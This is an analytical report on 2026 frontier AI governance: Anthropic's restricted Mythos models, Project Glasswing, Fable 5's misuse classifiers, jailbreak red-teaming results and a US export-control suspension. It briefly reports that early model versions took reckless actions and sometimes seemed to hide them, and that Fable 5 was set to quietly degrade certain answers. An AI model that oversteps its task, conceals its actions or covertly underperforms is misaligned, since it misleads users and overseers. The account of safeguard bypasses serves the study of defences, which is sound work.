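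Under the Code, a developer may do less testing if its new model is at least as safe as an earlier reference model whose risks it has found acceptable. This comparison serves a different purpose from the competitor clauses, and a competitor's dangerous model would not qualify as a reference. The developer must also know the reference model well enough to compare the two, which is easy for its own models and usually difficult for a rival's closed one.

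California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The state can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but the law does not set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model.

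SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, such as in a textbook, unless the other source is itself a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot discount information on the grounds that a rival's chatbot would also reveal it.

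The companies have written separate documents to meet these rules. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices correspond to SB 53 and the Code, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its broader internal practices. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz objects that this lets a company submit one document for the law and keep a different one "for real". SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so if a promise to delay a release appears only in the voluntary policy, the company may be able to change that promise without changing its legal duties.

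## Claude Mythos Preview: access for defenders only, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not plan to make generally available. The model was far better than its predecessors at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. Most of these organisations build or maintain important software.

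### From internal use to the announcement

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable and worried that it might damage the company's own computer systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company therefore held its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February.

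Anthropic staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and research, sometimes with little supervision, while a small team tested it on real software. In March, news of the model leaked before Anthropic was ready to announce it, but the model's weights did not leak. By 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, many of the Glasswing partners had been using the model for several weeks.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

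Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers four kinds of catastrophic risk, and the company concluded that none required it to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but judged its protections sufficient either way. It put the model below the threshold for new kinds of weapon, because experts found the model good at combining published knowledge but poor at judging which new plans were feasible. It considered the risk from the model's own misbehaviour very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also put the model below the threshold for automated research, with less confidence than for any previous model.

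Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that the decision to limit access "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It could have offered the model to everyone without breaking the policy, as long as it kept the protections against using the model to develop weapons.

Anthropic instead cited the model's dual-use hacking ability. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Anthropic had been most worried that the model could go beyond finding complex flaws, turning them into exploits (working attacks) and combining these into a complete attack.

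Anthropic also expected other developers to build models with similar abilities before long, so it wanted defenders to use the time before then. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare the situation with the arrival of fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool of defence. Anthropic's researchers expect language models to favour defenders in the long run too, but think attackers could gain more in the short run if developers release such models carelessly.

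Because the decision was made outside the policy, Anthropic had no preset criterion for restricting the model or for lifting the restriction. It said only that it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous answers, and that it would try them first on an upcoming, less capable Claude Opus model. It did not specify how well the safeguards would have to work.

### The evidence of what the model could do

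Anthropic's most direct comparison with an older model used Mozilla's Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in version 147 that Mozilla fixed in version 148, but it produced working exploits for them only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this experiment into a standard test with five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes. In those 250 attempts, Mythos Preview built a working exploit 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

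The score makes the result look broader than it was. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which the model picked out as the most promising wherever it started. The test also left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which confines a program once an attacker has hijacked it, so the exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. It could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and not reliably. In separate work, Mythos Preview built an attack that escaped a browser's sandboxes.

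A second test covered about 1,000 open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 points where a program accepts input. Anthropic graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 only once. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs with all current security updates.

The gap was smaller on CyberGym, a public benchmark in which a model must reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions. Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, which Anthropic later raised to 74%. Scores on known flaws are hard to interpret because a model's training data may have included the answers. Carlini and colleagues therefore concentrated on unknown flaws, called zero-days, which the model could not have memorised.

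Mythos Preview found thousands of these that Anthropic rated as serious, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tools had tested the line of code containing it five million times. Anthropic's researchers thought this flaw would be hard to exploit.

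At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Anthropic could not describe the rest without helping attackers, so outsiders could not check most of them. But Anthropic had paid security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. This supports the claim that many of the flaws were serious, but it does not establish how many, because Anthropic sent the most severe reports for review first and the rest may include more mistakes.

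Some evidence also suggested that the model helped people who were not security experts. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. This was an anecdote rather than an uplift trial, and the engineers were skilled programmers.

The main independent evidence came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one, The Last Ones, a model has to take over a company's network in 32 steps. According to The Decoder, AISI estimates that this would take human experts about 20 hours, and Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. In May, AISI reported that a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to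 complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Other outside testers, whose results appear in the system card, concluded that the model could autonomously attack at least small company networks with weak security. Their simulated networks lacked many of the defences that real ones have, which made them easier targets. The version they tested failed to take over a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox. They noted that its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the scores are lower bounds.

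### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic chose the partners itself. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Repairing an operating system or browser protects everyone who installs the update, so a small group of partners could protect far more people outside it. Anthropic's terms restricted the partners to cybersecurity work, but they could examine open-source software as well as their own. Maintainers of open-source projects could apply through a separate programme.

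In early June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They included healthcare, energy and communications providers, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. By the time of the announcement, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for about 5,000 searches the size of the OpenBSD one. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The credits did not pay programmers to repair the flaws that were found. Anthropic separately donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

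To limit cyber misuse, Anthropic selected partners carefully and monitored their use of the model. Misuse classifiers sorted requests and answers into three categories but blocked none of the traffic, because partners needed the model to do work that can look like an attack. In the system card, Anthropic also described what it planned to block in future models released to the public.

| Category | Example | Under Project Glasswing | Planned for general release |
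|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing a computer worm | Monitored | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Monitored | Blocked in many or most cases |
| Dual use | Finding a flaw | Monitored | No block announced |

The classifiers for chemical and biological weapons continued to block requests, since a partner repairing software has no need for such answers.

On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access and accepts applications from security teams. In November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest model of this class was still available only to vetted organisations. By then the closed partner programme had become a form of trusted access, like OpenAI's Daybreak.

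### How the flaws reach the people who can repair them

Publishing a software flaw immediately warns users but also tells attackers where to look. Reporting it only to the maintainer avoids alerting attackers, but the maintainer may ignore the report for years. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the maintainer time to fix it and publishes the details later. A deadline puts pressure on the maintainer because the details will come out whether or not the fix is ready.

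Anthropic set a limit of 135 days (90 plus 45) between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. If it reported one on 7 April, it would publish by 20 August at the latest. Until then, it has published hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it changes if anyone alters a word. When Anthropic releases a report, readers can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the report in April. The hash does not show how serious the flaw is, so readers cannot check that until the report is published.

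The deadline begins only when the maintainer receives the report. Before that, Anthropic sorts the flaws and has professionals check the most severe ones, so that volunteers who maintain free software do not receive thousands of unreliable reports. A flaw can therefore wait in Anthropic's queue with no deadline. Anthropic said it might eventually have to relax these checks because of the number of reports, and promised to announce any change in advance.

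Releasing a fix also carries risk, because the update shows attackers what the maintainer changed, and many users take weeks or longer to install it. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write working exploits for flaws that were known but not yet widely patched. Once attackers have a similar model, users who are slow to install an update could be in more danger than if the flaw had stayed undiscovered.

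### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger

Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly to Mythos Preview on a range of tests and had launched without leading to a disaster. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence. It built one index from about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

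Epoch AI says much of the disagreement arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the partners received a much stronger one in April. Several older benchmarks were also so easy for both models that they could not show a difference.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing also funded much more searching, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it.

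A test on curl, widely used software for transferring data, also gave modest results. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. However, other AI tools had already searched curl's code, which is among the most carefully checked in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. Anthropic's decision to restrict the model is therefore better supported than its publicity about the model, because the company acted mainly on the exploits, where the evidence is strong. The thousands of flaws the model discovered received more attention, but they are weaker evidence that it was more dangerous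 than existing models.

### Commercial motive and unequal access

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how capable it is, as critics of GPT-2 had complained in 2019. Anthropic's announcement included scores showing that Mythos Preview beat all earlier models on several programming tests. The partners were large potential customers who would pay for the model after the credits ran out, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, offered it through their cloud services. But Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone else for two months and spent heavily on credits. The company had both commercial and safety motives, and the evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. Whatever its motives, the exploit tests and AISI's results are evidence that the model was dangerous.

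The programme also favoured some defenders over others. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that the June expansion covered countries friendly to the United States, such as France, Japan and South Korea. A hospital outside those countries still benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but the programme does not help it with flaws in software used only in its own region. Large banks and security companies could examine their private systems months before smaller competitors. Anthropic said it intended to widen the programme's geographic reach, and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

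Widening access adds risk, because each extra partner is another way for an outsider to get in. There were reports that people outside the programme had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. This was less serious than the LLaMA leak, since Glasswing's partners used the model through an interface and never received the weights, so Anthropic could close an account once it discovered the problem. But Anthropic had only its monitoring to discover it, and until then anyone using a partner's access would have had nearly all of the partner's hacking capability, because requests were not blocked.

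### The timing of the risk report

On the day it announced the model, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which examines whether Mythos Preview might take harmful actions of its own accord. Critics thought the analysis came too late. By then, staff had been using Mythos Preview for 42 days, and outside partners for several weeks. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy required such an analysis when Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, and the policy already contained the 30-day rule for internal models.

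Anthropic has a reasonable defence on both points. "Publicly" may mean that any member of the public can use the model, and nobody outside the programme could use this one. The 30-day period was to begin only when Anthropic determined that an internal model posed significantly greater risks, and the policy set no deadline for that determination. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may not amount to a significant increase. But the system card applies the rule about releasing a more capable model, which suggests that Anthropic treated Glasswing as such a release. If so, it is hard to see why the partners' earlier access did not count. The policy had separate rules for internal use and public deployment, but no clear rule for a model that only selected outsiders could use.

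The update also did not cover harm that Mythos Preview might cause through its use outside Anthropic, because the model was not generally available. Although the partners were few, they included companies whose software runs on a large share of the world's computers. Early versions of the model had occasionally taken reckless measures to finish a difficult task and, in rare cases, seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic reported that the final version was better behaved than any of its earlier models. It also acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors were dangerous at this level of capability, but considered them unacceptable for stronger models.

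### What the delay cost Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company on X against criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He listed nine decisions, including holding back Mythos, that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility"*, quotes him on the Mythos decision: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Amodei said the delay lasted from February, when Anthropic first had models of this class, to June, when it made one generally available with stronger cyber safeguards.

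On 24 February, about three and a half months before the June launch, Anthropic had only an early version of the model that still needed testing. Developers also commonly use new models internally for some weeks before release. If Anthropic would otherwise have launched on 7 April, the restriction delayed general availability by about two months.

The size of the lead depends on the ability measured. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was about four months further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5, although their confidence intervals overlap. Mythos Preview also did better in AISI's tests, but these included few attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for the newer Mythos Preview. If the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five by chance. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling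 Tower, which GPT-5.5 never did, and this makes a real difference more likely.

Anthropic could not sell a lead in hacking to the general public, because it planned to block most such uses in any general release. The commercial loss depended on the model's lead in other work, where the evidence is less clear. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes how the technologist Ramez Naam compared general ability across companies and placed Mythos Preview only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison was meaningful. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, wrote in July that no company had released a model as good as Mythos or its public version, Fable, according to NDTV Profit's *From Critic To Admirer?* (2026). That is an informal opinion, but it suggests that Anthropic still had some lead after the delay.

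Amodei's claim is therefore plausible if a typical customer valued the model's general lead at a few months, but too high if Naam was right. The price would also have limited Anthropic's earnings. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens, more than three times the price of Mythos 5.2 in November, so many customers might have kept using a cheaper model.

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview throughout the delay. In an internal survey, they estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (the geometric mean of their answers). Anthropic thought that this less than doubled the overall pace of its research, partly because experiments also need computing power. The company gave up sales during the delay, and rivals had more time to launch a comparable product, but it could still use the model to develop its successors.

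## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched a successor to Mythos Preview in two versions with the same weights. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small group of vetted organisations. Fable 5 has misuse classifiers that keep the public from using its most advanced abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic lifts some of these blocks for users of Mythos 5. This approach restricts particular capabilities, whereas in April Anthropic had restricted access to the whole of Mythos Preview.

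This approach depends on the classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered all existing safeguards insufficient. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem. But it did not publish a numerical standard for the safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it did not expect the classifiers to be perfect, but did expect them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

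### What happens to a request

The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train an imitation of it. At launch, they were set to block requests for Fable 5 to find security flaws in a program.

1. A probe of the model's internal activity screens the conversation, as it does all traffic.
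2. If the probe flags the conversation, a second classifier, itself a language model, examines it.
3. The system combines the two verdicts and either lets Fable 5 answer or blocks it.
4. After a block in Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 handles the request, and a notice tells the user which model it went to.

Developers who use the API get a refusal by default, with a category that gives the reason. They can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer automatically instead.

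Handing a request over inconveniences a harmless user less than refusing it. It also limits what an attacker can gain, because Fable 5 with its classifiers performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. This conclusion is about marginal risk relative to the company's own earlier model, and it holds only while the classifiers work.

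The classifiers sometimes block a task only after it is under way. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. An attacker might therefore get some help before the block, but would rarely get through a long task.

### Who gets Mythos 5

Project Glasswing's partners could switch from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 on the first day. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for them so they could find flaws and develop exploits to test their own defences. It also planned to give selected biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards still in place. Under this plan, one stolen account would not give access to both sets of capabilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both less than half as expensive as Mythos Preview,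 at $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens.

At first Anthropic chose Mythos 5's users in consultation with the US government. It later let organisations apply through two programmes, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for life scientists. The cyber programme was already giving vetted users more freedom with Opus 4.8 in June, and by November it also covered Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 lists who may apply but not what checks they must pass, so readers cannot tell how hard it would be for an impostor to get in.

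Anthropic also monitors users after admitting them. At launch, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic from business customers. Anthropic said it would use this data only for safety, such as detecting attacks spread over many requests, and would log every time a person looked at it. The rule was a problem for companies with confidential data. Anthropic has since designed a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure and checks it there automatically. Until that system is ready, some customers in the Cyber Verification Program can use Mythos 5.2 with no retention. This exemption weakens monitoring where it matters most, because these customers have the fewest blocks on their use.

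### The danger as Anthropic assessed it

Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's Firefox test, it built a working exploit in 88% of attempts, compared with 71% for Mythos Preview and 9% for Opus 4.8. AISI found the two Mythos models about equal. Mythos 5 completed The Last Ones, a simulated corporate attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, but it never completed the industrial simulation that Mythos Preview had completed three times.

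Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still had no cyber threshold, but its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for California's law, has two tiers of cyber risk. Tier 1 models give meaningful technical help but need people to complete a large operation, while Tier 2 models can run whole operations by themselves and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in Tier 1, so the extra blocks were voluntary, as the limits on Mythos Preview had been.

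The biological assessment was a closer call. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied the same kind of protections it had used for earlier models. It judged the model below the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. It thought the model could speed up a well-funded team of experts and materially improve their chances of success.

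The strongest evidence for crossing the second threshold came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six teams, each with one biologist and one expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the teams without such a specialist beat every team that had one, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. However, all six teams had the model, so the exercise could not show how large that advantage would have been without it. If the two kinds of team were equally good, teams without a specialist would take the top two places one time in five by chance.

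In other tests, however, Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams planned a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

Because the judgement was so close, Anthropic redirected most requests about biology and chemistry away from Fable 5, not just those about weapons. It concluded that the risk from novel weapons was low but higher than for any previous model. The classifiers cannot protect against theft of the weights, and Anthropic thought a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards.

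### Tests of the classifiers

Before the launch, Anthropic and outside testers tried to get past the cyber safeguards. Anthropic was more worried about universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all blocked tasks at once, than about jailbreaks that work for a single task.

| Tester | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two jailbreaks for single tasks and no universal one, in about 100,000 attempts |
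| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No jailbreak in 2,000 submissions |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of tasks, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7 |
| AISI | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | Answers to single harmful questions within hours, and partial success on longer tasks after about two more days |
| Trajectory Labs, a security company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One working browser exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |

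The bug bounties probably made the safeguards look stronger than they were. Participants could not use the API, which would have let them automate attacks, or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. AISI was still testing when Anthropic launched the model and warned that its early results did not measure how robust the safeguards were compared with others. Together, the tests support Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than the company's earlier public models, but they covered only a short period, and attackers would have no time limit.

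### False alarms and what Anthropic changed

Anthropic said that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, so it is not a false-alarm rate. In a hypothetical million sessions, 50,000 might trigger a classifier and 1,000 might be malicious. Even if the classifiers caught every malicious session, 98% of the sessions they interrupted would be harmless.

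Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects when used without a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's request). But that test counted only refusals in general areas of Anthropic's usage policy, so it does not show how often requests from security engineers or biologists were needlessly handed to Opus 4.8.

Many of the false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a small mistake or a minor jailbreak would not let a dangerous one through. It made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, because it wanted to launch quickly and could make the classifiers more precise later. Users got the model sooner but were interrupted more often. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the filters as quite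 sensitive and frustrating, but said Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent.

Anthropic narrowed the biology classifiers first. On 7 August it announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a change had cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in its tests. Users could ask more of their everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork without being switched to another model.

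On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic said its new cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false alarms, partly because they let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though not develop exploits for them. Some of the improvement therefore came from allowing more uses rather than from distinguishing attackers from defenders more accurately. The new rule was close to what Anthropic had planned in April for public models.

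### The restriction on AI development

Anthropic restricted help with AI development for a different reason. It was concerned that Fable 5 would help other companies build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. The restriction covers work such as building the systems that train a large model or designing AI chips, and Anthropic says it should not affect most AI research. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the company argued that the classifiers would also stop the customers most willing to break those terms.

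At launch this restriction was hidden. Fable 5 would give worse answers without telling the user, according to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic planned to do this by altering the request, adjusting the model's internal activity, or using a lightly retrained version. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Hiding the restriction had a practical advantage, because a company that breaks the rules could learn from a notice when to rephrase its request or use another model. But it also meant that researchers could not know whether a bad answer came from the model's limits or from the restriction, so outsiders comparing models on AI research could have underestimated Fable 5. Interconnects accepted the visible filters but called the hidden restriction the damaging part of Anthropic's safety story.

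Anthropic reversed part of the policy within days. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. By 11 June Anthropic had revised the system card. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in cybersecurity and biology, and API users would receive a reason for any refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

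The notice addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the conflict of interest. Anthropic's own researchers used Mythos 5 extensively for AI development before the launch, and the restriction kept some of that help from rivals. The safety argument would be more convincing if Anthropic offered the same help to competitors that could show their safeguards were equally good, as it does for verified security teams. Rivals can still use Opus 4.8's answers or their own models, so they lose only the difference between Fable 5 and the best alternative. The restriction may do little to slow them, which weakens both the safety case for it and the suspicion that it gives Anthropic a large advantage.

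The distillation classifier also affects competitors, but its purpose is easier to defend. A model trained on Fable 5's answers could have many of the same abilities with none of the safeguards, and Anthropic could not withdraw it.

### The export-control suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing a Mythos or Fable model to any other country or to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) said the requirement covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Its other models, including Opus 4.8,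 stayed available.

According to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department can set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

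The government acted after it learnt that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic argued that several weaker public models could provide everything the researchers had obtained this way, so the marginal risk was negligible. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that administration officials complained the company had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously. Anthropic's comparison with other models is relevant evidence, but the company ran the tests itself, and the government did not publish its own assessment.

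Access returned in stages.

| Date | Government action | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Requires a licence for both models | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Exempts listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only | Still off | Returning to approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Lifts the licence requirement for both | Back worldwide from 1 July | Still limited to a set of US organisations |

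The suspension lasted 18 days from the first letter to the last. Defenders lost the most during the first two weeks. The problem concerned Fable 5's safeguards, most of which Mythos 5 was meant to work without, yet Glasswing's partners lost access as well. The government may have had a separate concern about foreign users of Mythos 5, but it did not say so publicly. It restored Mythos 5 first, which suggests that it trusted a list of approved users more than it trusted classifiers.

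Anthropic trained a new classifier before Fable 5 returned. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own report, says that in more than 99% of cases the classifier blocked the technique Amazon had found, but that it also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says some users complained of worse performance within days of the model's return. More frequent handovers to Opus 4.8 could explain some of these complaints, though nobody appears to have measured this.

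Anthropic also publicly committed to giving the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had already mentioned a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. In his final letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model.

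### Who decided

Until 12 June, Anthropic decided what to release, to whom and with which blocks. The government then overruled it with a letter, although the executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation on new models. That letter covered use by Anthropic's foreign staff, so it applied to internal deployment, which developers normally control alone. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

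The legal basis was uncertain. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

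Export controls were also poorly suited to a model with restricted capabilities. They depend on users' location and nationality, whereas Anthropic's safeguards depend on what users ask for. An American criminal could have kept access under the order if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, but a French hospital would have needed a licence. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* called the controls a "blunt tool".

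Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. But it argued that a standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases if applied to every developer, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

Neither side had a published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The first criterion measures marginal risk, so the score would fall as rivals released stronger models. The draft sets out how developers should respond to a jailbreak but does not bind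 the government.

The government also continued to influence access to Mythos 5 after its order ended. After 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer the model to Glasswing's foreign partners, but it still coordinated with the government before restoring their access.

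## OpenAI's tiers of access, from GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Astra

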